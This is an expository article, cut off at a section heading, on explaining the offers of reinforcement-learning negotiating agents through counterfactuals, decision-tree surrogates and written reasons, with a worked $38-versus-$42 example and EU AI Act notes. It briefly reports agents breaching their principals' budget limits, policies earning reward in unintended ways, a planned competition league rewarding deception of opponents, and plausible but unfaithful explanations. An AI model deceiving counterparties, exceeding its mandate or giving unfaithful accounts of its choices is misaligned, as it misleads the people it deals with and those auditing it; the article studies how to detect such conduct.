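# Explaining the offers of negotiating agents trained by reinforcement learning: counterfactuals, decision trees, written reasons and their limits

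## Negotiating agents and the questions an auditor asks

A negotiating agent is a computer program that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. Chang (2020) traces research on such programs back to the 1980s in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For much of that time, people wrote the agents' tactics by hand, as formulas or rules. Some firms now use automated negotiators in their business. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* that Walmart's systems conclude binding contracts with thousands of its minor suppliers, but they judge that today's commercial tools mostly make the conversation smoother and do little strategic work.

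Newer agents learn their tactics by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the moves that scored well. Nobody writes down why such an agent should offer $38 rather than $42. The principal whose money it spends may want to know, and so may an auditor. An auditor here is anyone who must judge whether the agent's conduct was acceptable, usually without reading its code.

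### Bargaining by alternating offers

Two-party negotiation between programs nearly always follows the alternating offers protocol, which *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes as standard. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. The turns continue until the parties agree, one leaves or the deadline passes. The matters in dispute, such as price, delivery date or the number of days a new employee must spend in the office, are called issues. Each offer sets a value for every issue, and *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) writes it as a list (*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ) with one entry for each of the *m* issues. If price is the only issue, an offer is a single number.

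The deadline matters because in most versions of the game both sides get nothing if they miss it. Chang describes the extreme case, in which only one round is left and the party making the offer has all the power, since the other can only accept it or get nothing. A sensible negotiator therefore behaves differently with six rounds left than with one.

Each side also has a reservation value, the worst deal it would accept. This is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would take. The gap between a party's reservation value and the deal it gets is its surplus. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a buyer with reservation price *b* who pays *p* gains *b* − *p*, and a seller with reservation price *s* gains *p* − *s*. Both gain, or at least do not lose, at any price from *s* to *b*. If *b* is lower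 than *s*, no such price exists, and the right outcome is no deal. Neither party can see the other's reservation price, so they bargain without knowing whether any price would be acceptable to both.

### What the training leaves behind

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything the agent bases its next move on, here the offers so far, the time left and its private limits. The policy is the learned rule that turns the state into the agent's next move. The reward is a number the designer computes from the result, and training adjusts the policy to raise it.

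The contract negotiator in *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the parts of a negotiating agent at a small scale. Two agents bargain over which of six clauses a contract should contain. Each clause is worth a positive or negative number of points to each agent, and an offer consists of six yes-or-no decisions. The state includes the agent's own point values, the other side's latest offer and its own previous one. A neural network, a large set of numerical weights arranged in layers, uses the state to compute a probability for each possible number of clauses to change in the other side's offer. A hand-written rule then picks which clauses to change, choosing those that add the most points.

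Suppose the six clauses are worth 2, −6, −2, −4, 7 and 3 points, and the other side proposes to include the first, second, third and sixth. The network returns "three". The rule removes the second and third clauses and adds the fifth, which raises the agent's score from −3 to 12, the highest possible. Anyone can explain why those three clauses changed by reading the rule, which a programmer wrote. But a more patient agent might have changed one clause at a time. The network's weights produced the number three, and no line in the system gives a reason for choosing it.

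Training set the weights over half a million practice negotiations between the two agents. After each one, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly, making moves that had led to a good reward more probable and moves that had led to a bad one less so. Sunder and colleagues also varied the reward. One version of the agent, which the paper calls selfish, received whatever points it had earned. The other, called prosocial, received its points only if both sides had gained and neither could have gained more without making the other worse off. Otherwise it received a penalty. When they trained the two kinds against each other, the selfish kind averaged 0.73 of the maximum score and the prosocial kind 0.55. Nothing in the network is labelled "selfish"; the agents differ in how the designers scored them. Both agents share one set of weights, and an identity number in the input, 0 or 1,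 marks which of the two is to move.

An auditor can still consult two things the designer wrote down, the contents of the state and the reward. The state limits which explanations of an offer can be true. If the agent never received the supplier's name, the name cannot have affected the offer, except through something else in the state that is correlated with it. The reward is less informative than it looks. It records what the designer chose to reward, but a policy can earn that reward in ways nobody intended.

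### Numerical bidders and language models

Two kinds of program now learn to negotiate through reinforcement learning. Numerical bidders, the first kind, exchange only offers. A current example is SAC Agent, which tied for first place in the main league of the 2025 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest among research teams. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent in that league met several opponents in turn. In one scenario, the agent was a job hunter who talks to one employer after another and keeps the best deal. SAC Agent is named after soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and its learned part controls only how fast the agent lowers its demands as time runs out.

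Chang sets out the usual formula for a concession tactic of this type. If the agent's best outcome counts as 1 and its worst acceptable outcome as 0, then after *t* of *T* rounds it demands

1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/*c*),

where *c* is the concession factor. Halfway to the deadline an agent with *c* = 0.5 still demands 0.75, and an agent with *c* = 2 has already come down to about 0.29. The formula is perfectly readable, and a manager could learn it in five minutes. It does not help much with the question of why a trained network would choose the stubborn setting today and the soft one tomorrow.

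The other kind of negotiating agent is a language model, which negotiates in ordinary sentences. Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models from Alibaba. The models first learned to imitate sample negotiations, then were trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, with binding offers kept separate from the chat. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning recovered deals but reduced their share of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the reward. A principal who noticed the trained agent settling a little too eagerly would therefore find the cause in the reward, not in anything the agent wrote.

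A language model's state is also much less strictly defined. The seller that Liu and colleagues trained conditions on the full text of its conversations with all buyers, the product description and list price, its private cost floor, a record of the offers exchanged with each buyer, and the number of messages it has left. Almost anything in those conversations might have influenced an offer, so explanations are harder to rule out. Unlike a numerical bidder, a language model can write a reason for its move, but that reason is further output from the same weights, and an auditor needs evidence to tell whether it matches what led to the offer.

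### An invented example

It helps to have a case in which the truth is known. The following one is invented, and far simpler than any real policy.

A buyer's agent is negotiating the price of one item, with a private budget of $50 set by its principal. The seller has just lowered the asking price from $47 to $44, and six rounds remain. The agent offers $38. Its hidden rule is to offer $38 if at least four rounds remain and the seller's last concession was at least $2, and to offer $42 otherwise. The people in the example cannot see this rule, but the reader can check any explanation against it.

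| Rounds left | Seller's last concession | Buyer's budget | Agent's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3 | $50 | $38 |
| 3 | $3 | $50 | $42 |
| 6 | $1 | $50 | $42 |
| 6 | $3 | $40 | $38 |
| 3 | $3 | $40 | $42, over budget |

The budget is part of the state, but neither it nor the asking price of $44 affects the offer. The agent also makes a worse offer after a larger concession, so a seller who had conceded $1 instead of $3 would have received a better one. A programmer would be unlikely to write such a rule on purpose, but training might well produce it if the sellers the agent practised against tended to keep conceding once they had started.

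### Who wants to know, and what

The principal has money at stake and has watched the agent bid $6 under the asking price. The obvious questions are why it made this offer and why it did not offer $42, which would have been within budget and might have closed the deal. "Why not $42?" can mean "what would have had to be different about the situation for the agent to offer $42?", which can be answered from the table. It can also mean "what would have happened if the agent had offered $42?", which cannot be answered from the hidden rule because the outcome depends on the seller.

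An auditor cares less about one offer than about whether the agent would always behave this way. Here it would do so with every seller who concedes $2 or more while four rounds remain, so suppliers who concede early get systematically lower offers. Whether that is shrewd or objectionable depends on the principal's policy towards its suppliers, but an auditor who sees only a single offer and a reason for it cannot raise the issue.

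An auditor also asks whether the agent stayed within its mandate, the set of limits that the principal imposed. For the $38 offer, the record is enough to show that it did, without any explanation, since 38 is less than 50. The last row of the table shows how a breach could occur. A principal with $40 to spend would see acceptable offers of $38 for several rounds and then, near the deadline, an offer of $42, unless a separate check stopped it. Real agents do breach their limits. Bergemann and colleagues found that leading language models, without special training, sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal. Liu and colleagues instructed their seller never to go below its cost floor and deducted reward whenever it did, which makes a breach less likely but does not rule it out.

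The counterparty, the person or agent on the other side, may ask the same questions but with different interests. A seller would want to know whether the low offer reflects the market, the agent's budget or its own concession. In the example, an honest reply would show the seller how to get $42. Counterparties have some reason to be suspicious. Aydoğan and colleagues report that the organisers planned a league, for a later edition of the competition, that rewards an agent partly for how well it deceives its opponent. The organisers also ran a pilot in which conference participants conducted 1,456 negotiations, some of them against autonomous agents, and concluded that negotiation strategies need to become more explainable to people.

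The European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that a deployer, the firm or body using an AI system, bases on that system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, other than the critical infrastructure systems in its point 2. That list, which INNOQ's *Annex III* condenses, covers such areas as education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. It does not include purchasing, so Article 86 does not cover an agent that haggles over the price of goods, and the demand for explanations of that agent's offers comes from principals and auditors instead. An agent that settled a worker's terms of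 employment could be covered. Article 86 shares the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, which the amending law of July 2026 left unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. But that amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the clause that classifies them as high-risk. Article 86 therefore seems to have formally applied since August 2026 but to cover no systems until December 2027, though no court has tested this reading.

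### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the offer, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. People easily judge the plausibility of every explanation they read, but they mostly cannot judge its faithfulness, because that requires some access to the policy.

Suppose the agent in the example offers $38 whether the budget is $45, $50 or $70, but the principal is told, "Your budget is $50, so the agent bid $38 to leave itself room to come up." This account is false, but most managers would accept it because competent human buyers talk this way. A principal who believed it might lower the budget to make the agent bid more cautiously, but this would have no effect.

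Now suppose the principal is told, "The agent bid $38 because at least four rounds remained and the seller had just conceded at least $2. Your budget and the seller's asking price played no part." This explanation is true, but many principals would take it for a malfunction, because they expect a buyer to consider the asking price. The explanation is faithful without being plausible. The discomfort it causes is useful, because the policy really is odd and the principal ought to know about it.

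"The agent bid low because there was plenty of time" names only one of the two conditions. Anyone who relied on it would expect a bid of $38 after a $1 concession, but the agent would bid $42. "The agent was waiting for the seller to concede again" is harder to classify. The hidden rule involves no forecast of the seller and no waiting. Training may have favoured the rule because sellers who concede $3 with plenty of time left tend to concede again, but that explains how the policy arose, not what determined this offer. A larger network might compute something like a forecast before it bids, and the same sentence could then be faithful, so an auditor cannot judge its faithfulness from the wording alone.

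An auditor can't tell from the offer which of the four accounts is right either. The only recorded fact is that the agent bid $38 with six rounds left. All four accounts fit it, and many rules that nobody has thought of would also fit. To distinguish them, the auditor has to find out what the policy does in states that did not occur, such as one with the same seller and six rounds left but a budget of $45.

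## The case for counterfactual statements

An auditor who suspects that the budget caused the $38 offer can rerun the negotiation with a budget of $45. If the agent still bids $38, the auditor has much less reason to suspect the budget. A counterfactual statement describes the result of such a test by stating what would have followed if something had been different, such as a smaller concession or a higher bid.

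People who favour counterfactual statements base their case on how people ask questions. A manager who asks "why $38?" has usually expected some other number. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) call what happened the fact and what the questioner had in mind the foil. They hold that people naturally ask about the contrast between the two. The foil also shortens the answer. A full account of the $38 offer would cover every number in the network, but an account of why it was $38 rather than $42 needs to cover only what made the difference between those two offers.

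Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, add that most techniques for explaining AI systems serve developers, whereas counterfactuals suit people with no technical training. A counterfactual includes few features of the situation, usually in everyday terms, and often suggests what to do next. For example, a rejected loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the decision knows what to change. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) says that the causal form of a counterfactual helps people assign blame, which may be the relevant advantage for an auditor.

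Counterfactual statements can also be tested. Anyone who can run the policy can check the claim "The agent would have offered $42 if the seller had conceded $1" by entering that state and looking at the offer. An explanation such as "The agent wanted to leave room to come up" gives an auditor nothing to test.

Researchers developed the methods below for reinforcement learning agents that crossed small grids, drove on a simulated motorway, landed spacecraft or dosed insulin. None of these agents negotiated, so the methods need some adaptation for bargaining, which the $38 offer can illustrate.

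### Three things that can change

A counterfactual about a negotiating agent can alter the situation, the offer or the policy.

| Kind | What changes | Question about the $38 offer |
|---|---|---|
| State counterfactual | The situation; the policy stays as it is | What would have had to be different for the agent to offer $42? |
| Action counterfactual | The offer; the situation stays as it is | What would probably have followed if the agent had offered $42? |
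| Policy counterfactual | The policy itself | How would the agent have to bargain differently to earn $1 more on average? |

The manager's "why not $42?" could mean either of the top two questions, which require different computations. A manager looking at a single offer is less likely to ask the bottom question, but it suits an auditor.

### Changing the situation

Let *s* be the state that occurred, *π* the policy and *a*′ the offer the questioner had in mind. Finding a state counterfactual is then a search problem:

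choose *s*′ to minimise *d*(*s*, *s*′), subject to *π*(*s*′) = *a*′.

The distance *d* measures how much the imagined state *s*′ differs from the real one. The condition on the right requires the policy to make the other offer in *s*′.

In the example, the real state has six rounds left, a last concession of $3 and a budget of $50. Suppose that *d* counts each round and each whole dollar as one unit. Cutting the concession from $3 to $1 produces $42, at a distance of 2, and so does cutting the rounds from six to three, at a distance of 3. (With other units the order could reverse.) A system could report both results to the manager:

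> The agent offered $38. It would have offered $42 if the seller's last price cut had been $1 instead of $3, or if three rounds had been left instead of six.

This explanation is good by the standards of the example because it is true, identifies both conditions in the hidden rule, and reveals the odd treatment of generous sellers. The manager can see that this treatment is odd without knowing anything about networks.

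The designer partly decides what the state includes. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that an agent's choice can depend on its goal or its preference between objectives, as well as on what it observes. For example, a principal might give a purchasing agent one weight for price and another for fast delivery. If the state includes these weights, "With more weight on delivery, the agent would have offered $42" is also a state counterfactual, and the principal could act on it directly by changing the weights.

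The manager cannot act on the part about the seller's concession, because the seller has already come down by $3. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish such statements about the past from prefactuals, which concern the future, like "if you obtain a higher income, your next application will succeed". The distinction makes little difference for loan decisions. It can matter in a sequence of moves, because a state that looks almost identical to the present one may be impossible to reach from it. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a chess position that differs only slightly from the one on the board but that no series of legal moves could produce.

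### RACCER: a search through possible futures

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents a method for finding prefactuals. It searches for a short sequence of moves that leads from the present state to one in which the agent would make the other choice, rather than comparing states by their features. The method requires running the agent in any state, reading the values the agent assigns to its possible moves, and simulating what happens after each move, but it does not need the network's weights. For a negotiating agent, the simulation requires an opponent model, which is an assumed pattern of behaviour for the counterparty.

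RACCER scores each sequence of moves *A* by three quantities, all of which should be small:

- *R*, the number of moves in the sequence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- *F*, which is 1 minus the probability that the agent would itself choose those moves. The method computes this probability by multiplying together the probabilities of the single moves. (Gajcin and Dusparic call this quantity fidelity, a word with another meaning in work on decision trees.)
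- *S*, the chance that the sequence fails to deliver. The method plays the sequence *N* times in simulation, counts how often the agent ends up choosing *a*′, and sets *S* = 1 − (count/*N*).

The total is *L* = *αR* + *βF* + *γS*, where the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* express how much each quantity matters.

The search starts with a tree that contains only the present state. In each round it follows the tree down to an unexplored state, tries every available move there, and adds the resulting states as new branches. Because the same move can have several outcomes, it samples from the possible results. It then computes *L* for each new state and passes the values back up the tree. When choosing a path, it favours branches that have scored well, but it also gives each move a bonus proportional to √(ln *N*ₛ/*N*ₐ) so that it tries less-explored branches too. Here *N*ₛ is the number of visits to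 the state and *N*ₐ is the number of times the move has been tried there. After a fixed number of rounds, the search discards every state in which the agent would not choose *a*′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest *L*.

Now apply this to the manager who would have preferred $42. Suppose that the seller in the opponent model rarely makes two large concessions in a row, so that in eight of ten simulations its next concession is below $2. If the agent bids $38 now, as its policy dictates, it will bid $42 in the next round in those eight cases. That path takes one of the six remaining rounds, so *R* is 1/6, or about 0.17. *F* is 0, because the agent was going to make this move anyway, and *S* is 0.2. With equal weights of 1, *L* comes to about 0.37. The agent is also certain to bid $42 once only three rounds remain, provided the talks last that long. But that path takes three moves,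 which makes *R* 0.5, so its total cannot be lower than 0.5. The search returns the shorter path:

> If the seller's next concession is less than $2, the agent will offer $42 in the next round. This happened in eight of ten simulations.

In the tests that Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) describe in an earlier version of the paper, RACCER's search ran for 300 rounds with ten simulations per sequence. One test world was a five-by-five grid in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent needs a clear line of fire, and trees it has chopped down can grow back while it walks. The tests compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which generates an altered picture of the state without regard to the moves that lead there. In the dragon world, the agent made the wanted move in only 58% of the states that GANterfactual-RL generated, and 24% of those states broke the rules of the game. In every counterfactual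 that RACCER returned, the agent made the wanted move and the state followed the rules. This is not very surprising, since RACCER discards states in which the agent does not make the wanted move and builds its states by playing the game. The method is still useful for explaining offers because its explanations cannot contain an impossible negotiation.

### Generating the earlier state

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, arrive at state counterfactuals differently. They start from the premise that ordinary users cannot retrain a policy but can often change the environment in which it operates. Such users want to see how the world would have had to differ for the agent to do what they wanted.

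Some agents learn a world model alongside the policy. This second network predicts the next state from the current state and a move, so the agent can practise in simulation. Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model, which generates the previous state from the current state and the move that led to it. They train it on the agent's own recorded experience, with the order of events reversed and the rewards removed.

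To get an explanation, the user names the move the agent should have made. The forward model predicts the state that move would have led to, and the reverse model works back from that state to an earlier one in which the agent would have tended to make the move. In Singh and colleagues' test world, where a simulated robot makes coffee, the output is a picture of how the scene would have had to look for the robot to make that move, for instance with an object back in its usual place.

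For the $38 offer, the manager would name $42. The forward model would predict a negotiation with $42 on the table and five rounds left. The reverse model would generate a plausible predecessor, perhaps one with six rounds left and a last concession of $1. If the model has learned well, this is the same counterfactual the distance search found. Nobody has to decide how many rounds a dollar is worth, because the recorded negotiations determine which earlier states are likely.

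### Changing the offer

An action counterfactual leaves the situation alone and compares two offers by their consequences. The usual measure is the expected return. *Q*(*s*, *a*) stands for the total reward the agent can expect if it makes move *a* in state *s* and follows its own policy from then on. (Rewards that come later may count for less.) The comparison between the actual offer *a* and the alternative *a*′ is then

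Δ = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′).

A positive Δ favours the offer the agent made. One can estimate Δ by running rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the negotiation that start from the same state with each offer in turn.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) show such continuations directly to the user. Their method, COViz, answers "why *p* rather than *q*?" by displaying what happens after *p* beside what happens after *q*. They developed it for a car on a simulated motorway, which can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on.

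The program pauses the agent's drive at each state and looks up the agent's highest-ranked and second-ranked moves. It saves the state, forces the agent to take the second-ranked move, and then lets it follow its own policy again until the program has recorded seven states. Then it restores the saved state and lets the agent make its preferred move. After 200 simulated drives, every state has two recorded continuations, the one that occurred and the one that would have followed the second-ranked move. The viewer sees both cars in the same picture, with the hypothetical one in red, as their paths diverge.

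Two hundred drives produce far more pairs than anyone will watch, so COViz also ranks them. If *V* is the agent's own estimate of how much reward it can still collect from a state, the importance of a choice is

|*V*(last state after *p*) − *V*(last state after *q*)|.

In the study, the program kept only the four pairs with the largest gaps. An auditor with ten thousand recorded negotiations could use the same ranking to find the few offers that mattered most.

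In one pair of rollouts, the buyer's agent might offer $38 and the seller might come down from $44 to $41. Given a $3 concession and five rounds left, the agent repeats $38, and the seller accepts. In the other rollout, the agent offers $42 and the seller accepts at once. The buyer gains $12 with the $38 offer and $8 with the $42 offer. In the next pair, the seller might walk out after the $38 offer, leaving the buyer with $0 instead of $8. A single pair shows how an offer can play out, but judging the offer requires an average over many pairs.

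Suppose that many rollouts give these averages. After an offer of $38, the parties reach a deal 80% of the time, at an average price of $40, since about half of those sellers accept $38 and the rest hold out for $42. After an offer of $42, they reach a deal 95% of the time, at $42. With a budget of $50, and nothing gained when there is no deal, the two offers are worth

*Q*($38) = 0.80 × (50 − 40) = 8.0

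*Q*($42) = 0.95 × (50 − 42) = 7.6

and Δ is 0.4. In words:

> In simulated negotiations, offering $38 led to a deal 80% of the time, at an average price of $40. Offering $42 led to a deal 95% of the time, at $42. Against your $50 budget, offering $38 saved you an average of about 40 cents more per negotiation.

The sentence describes the offers, not the agent's thinking; the hidden rule contains no such calculation. The manager can use the sentence to judge whether $38 was a reasonable bid, given the opponent model that supplied the percentages. It also shows a choice that the principal may want to make instead of leaving it to the agent. A firm that would have to halt a production line without the item might gladly pay 40 cents to cut the risk of no deal from 20% to 5%.

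When a negotiation covers several issues, a single figure for expected return doesn't show how much each issue contributes. Amitai and colleagues therefore combine COViz with reward decomposition, which splits the expected return of each move into parts, one for each kind of reward. For a negotiating agent, the parts could be price and delivery date, so a manager could see that an offer is better on one and worse on the other.

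### Changing a whole course of bargaining

The alternative a manager has in mind may be a bargaining strategy rather than a single offer. For example, the manager may ask why the agent started low and climbed instead of opening at $42 and holding firm. Six of the works covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compare the agent's sequence of moves with an alternative sequence, mostly by the rewards each obtains. In some of them, the alternative comes from the user's question.

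Van der Waa and colleagues build a foil policy from such a question. They start with the values *Q* that the agent learned and add a bonus *Q*ᵤ for the moves the user named:

*Q*_foil(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *Q*ᵤ(*s*, *a*).

The bonus is large enough to overturn the agent's preference near the state in question and fades as the simulation moves away from it. The foil policy can still depart from the user's wording where something else pays better in the long run, so the comparison is with a sensible version of the user's idea. A simulation runs both policies forward. Separate classifiers translate the raw numbers into terms that the designer has chosen for the reader, which in a negotiation might be "seller still conceding" or "deadline close". The program then drops the consequences that both policies share and fits the rest into a sentence template:

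> Over the next three rounds the agent will mostly offer $38. Compared with holding at $42, this will probably lower the price but raise the risk that the seller leaves.

The user may not have exact numbers in mind. A purchasing manager might well ask, "What if the agent had bargained less aggressively?" *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to answer questions about agents that control physical processes, accepts foils described in words such as "aggressive" or "conservative" and constructs a matching scenario.

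### When the offer can be any price

Many of these counterfactuals are less useful when prices are continuous. The motorway car has only five moves, so its second choice is a real alternative. An agent that can bid any price might have $38 as its first choice and $38.01 as its second, and comparing those two futures would teach nobody anything. State counterfactuals have the same problem, because a trivial change in the situation could shift the bid by a cent. The question needs a margin, such as "what would have produced an offer of at least $42?". Gajcin and Dusparic observe in their survey that a passenger in a self-driving car may ask why the car took this route, but does not ask why the steering angle changed slightly. In bargaining, the equivalent question is about the whole series of offers.

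Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, work at that level. They take a completed run and look for another series of actions from the same starting point that stays close to the original but earns more. They measure closeness by adding up the relative changes:

*D* = Σ |*aᵢ* − *aᵢ*′| / (|*aᵢ*| + *δ*),

where *δ* is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a different agent, one free to bid any price, offered $38, $40 and $43 and closed at $43. The alternative series $39, $41 and $42 lies at a distance of 1/38 + 1/40 + 1/43, or about 0.07. If the seller in the simulation accepts the $42, the buyer's surplus rises from $7 to $8:

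> Offering $1 more in the first two rounds would have bought the item for $42 instead of $43.

No one can try every series of prices, so Dong and colleagues use reinforcement learning to search for alternatives. They train a new policy to maximise *G* − *λD*, where *G* is the total reward of the run, *D* measures how far it strays from the original, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty for straying. They apply the penalty once, at the end of each practice run. Their algorithm, TD3, suits continuous actions and yields one action in each state, so the explanation can give a specific price rather than a range. A single trained policy produces alternatives for a whole set of past runs.

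The method also lets the designer set rules that the alternative must obey. The designer marks certain states and fixes what the agent does in them, and the learner chooses the agent's actions in all other states. For example, a firm could require its agent to accept any asking price below $40, and the search would then return only alternatives that follow this rule.

Dong and colleagues' main example is insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. One recorded hour of treatment scored 12.8. One alternative scored 13.7 and also obeyed a rule to inject 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. In a second test, with a spacecraft landing on the moon, the method found a better-scoring alternative for 81% of the test runs. Rerunning the original policy did so for 61%, so much of that success required no special search. Such results are useful to a manager unhappy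 with a deal because they show how the agent could have done better, but they do not explain why the agent bid as it did.

### Changing the policy

A policy counterfactual applies to the agent's conduct in general. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, pose the question as follows: what is the smallest change to the policy that would bring its average performance to a chosen level? Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the policy *π* that minimises

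|*J*(*π*) − *R*| + *k* · *D*_KL(*π*₀ ‖ *π*).

*J*(*π*) is the average return of the new policy, *R* is the target and *π*₀ is the original policy. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they assign to the possible moves, averaged over the states the agent visits. The constant *k* sets how strongly the search favours policies close to the original.

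COUNTERPOL assumes a policy that assigns a probability to each move. Suppose that in the states where its rule calls for $38, the agent in the example makes that offer 95% of the time and offers $42 otherwise. Lowering the 95% to 85% gives a divergence of about 0.05 in those states, and lowering it to 10% gives about 2.0. States in which the agent behaves as before add nothing to the divergence, so the search favors leaving behavior unchanged.

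The procedure starts with a copy of the policy. The copy plays some practice episodes, ten in most of Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, and the procedure averages the returns. If the average is close enough to the target, the procedure stops. Otherwise it adjusts the network's weights slightly to move the return towards the target, while the divergence term limits how far the copy moves from a reference policy, and the copy plays again. Because this limit could keep the copy from ever reaching a distant target, the procedure periodically makes the current version the new reference, usually after every ten adjustments. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the procedure started with a policy whose average return was 235.6 and, given a target of 450, produced one that averaged 450.6.

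Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that when the target is the highest possible return, this search is equivalent to a family of standard training algorithms that improve a policy in small, restricted steps, so the explanation uses methods that developers already have. The search can also target a lower return, to show what would make the agent worse. For a moon lander with an average return of 50, the policy for a target of 100 descended more evenly and touched down slightly further to the left, between the flags. The policy for a target of 0 began with a free fall.

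COUNTERPOL produces another network, and someone still has to compare its behaviour with the original's and describe the difference. *BXRL* (2026) shows what such a description could look like, and also replaces the target return with a target for some measurable behaviour. In its example, a simulated car's collision score has to fall from 0.7 to 0.1. The explanation is that the policy must shift probability from "faster" to "slower" when another vehicle is close ahead, with little change elsewhere.

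An auditor who objects to the treatment of generous sellers could use this version. The behaviour to measure is how often a seller who concedes at least $2 with four or more rounds left receives the lower offer. The result might read:

> The agent offers $38 to 95% of sellers who concede early. To cut that share to 10%, it would have to offer these sellers $42 instead. Its offers to all other sellers could stay the same.

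The rollout values give a rough estimate of what the change would cost. If they hold for all such sellers, the agent now earns an average of 0.95 × 8.0 + 0.05 × 7.6, or $7.98, when it makes one of these offers. After the change it would earn 0.10 × 8.0 + 0.90 × 7.6, or $7.64. Treating those suppliers better would therefore cost the firm about 34 cents per negotiation, and a manager can decide whether that is worth paying without knowing how the agent works.

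## The case for decision trees that imitate the policy

A counterfactual statement about the $38 offer covers only one negotiation. A manager who reads that the agent would have offered $42 with three rounds left still does not know, without another test, how it treats a seller who refuses to lower the price. An auditor responsible for ten thousand negotiations cannot check each one this way. Supporters of decision trees want to show the agent's whole strategy on one page instead.

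A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the state. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which is the end of a branch and names a move. An exact tree for the example agent needs two questions:

> Are at least four rounds left?
> - No: offer $42.
> - Yes: was the seller's last concession at least $2?
>     - Yes: offer $38.
>     - No: offer $42.

The auditor can check this tree rule by rule. No leaf has a price above $42, so the agent will never break a budget of $42 or more. The budget appears in neither question, so it has no effect on any offer. Counterfactual tests could support that last claim for individual budgets, such as $45 or $70, but could not establish it for every budget. A tree can support the "never" and "always" statements that auditors often have to make.

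A trained network does not come with a decision tree, so someone has to fit one. The fitted tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy. What the auditor learns from it is true of the agent only where the tree and the policy agree.

### Fitting a tree to logged offers

In plain imitation, the simplest method, a developer collects states from past negotiations, records the agent's offer in each, and fits a tree to the pairs. The usual algorithm, CART, tries every question it can form from the state variables and keeps the one that best separates the offers. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups, and so on, until the groups are uniform or the tree reaches a size limit.

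A common measure of how mixed a group is, which Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, also use for cutting trees down, is the Gini index:

1 − Σ *pₖ*²,

where *pₖ* is the share of states in the group that have move *k*. The index is 0 when every state in the group has the same move.

Suppose the log of the example agent contains 1,000 states, and 700 of them have four or more rounds left. The agent offered $38 in 660 states and $42 in the other 340, so the index starts at 1 − 0.66² − 0.34², or about 0.45. The question "Are at least four rounds left?" produces a group of 300 states in which the agent always offered $42, with an index of 0, and a group of 700 in which it offered $38 in all but 40, with an index of about 0.11. Weighted by group size, the average falls to about 0.08. A question about the budget would leave it near 0.45,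 unless budgets happened to vary with the time left. If the developer allows only one question, the tree is therefore:

> Are at least four rounds left?
> - Yes: offer $38.
> - No: offer $42.

To find out how good a copy this is, one compares its moves with the policy's. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, define fidelity as

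*F* = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*τ*(*s*) = *π*(*s*)],

where *D* is a set of test states, |*D*| is their number, *τ* is the tree and *π* is the policy. The bracket counts 1 for each state *s* in which the two choose the same move and 0 for each in which they differ. The test states should be ones that played no part in the fitting, since a large tree can simply memorise the others.

Suppose a second log of 1,000 states has the same make-up. The one-question tree disagrees with the policy in 40 of the 700 early states, in all of which the seller had conceded less than $2, and in none of the 300 late ones. Its fidelity is 960/1,000, or 96%. On the early states alone, it would be 660/700, or about 94%. Because fidelity depends on which states are tested, a fidelity figure means little without a description of them.

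A manager can trace the $38 offer through the tree by starting at the top. Six rounds were left, so the answer is yes, and the leaf reads $38. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how to turn such a path into an answer to a "why" question by collecting the questions that lead to the chosen move. The exact tree would yield:

> The agent offered $38 because at least four rounds were left and the seller had just conceded at least $2.

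With the one-question tree, the sentence would stop after "were left".

### Why a plain copy drifts

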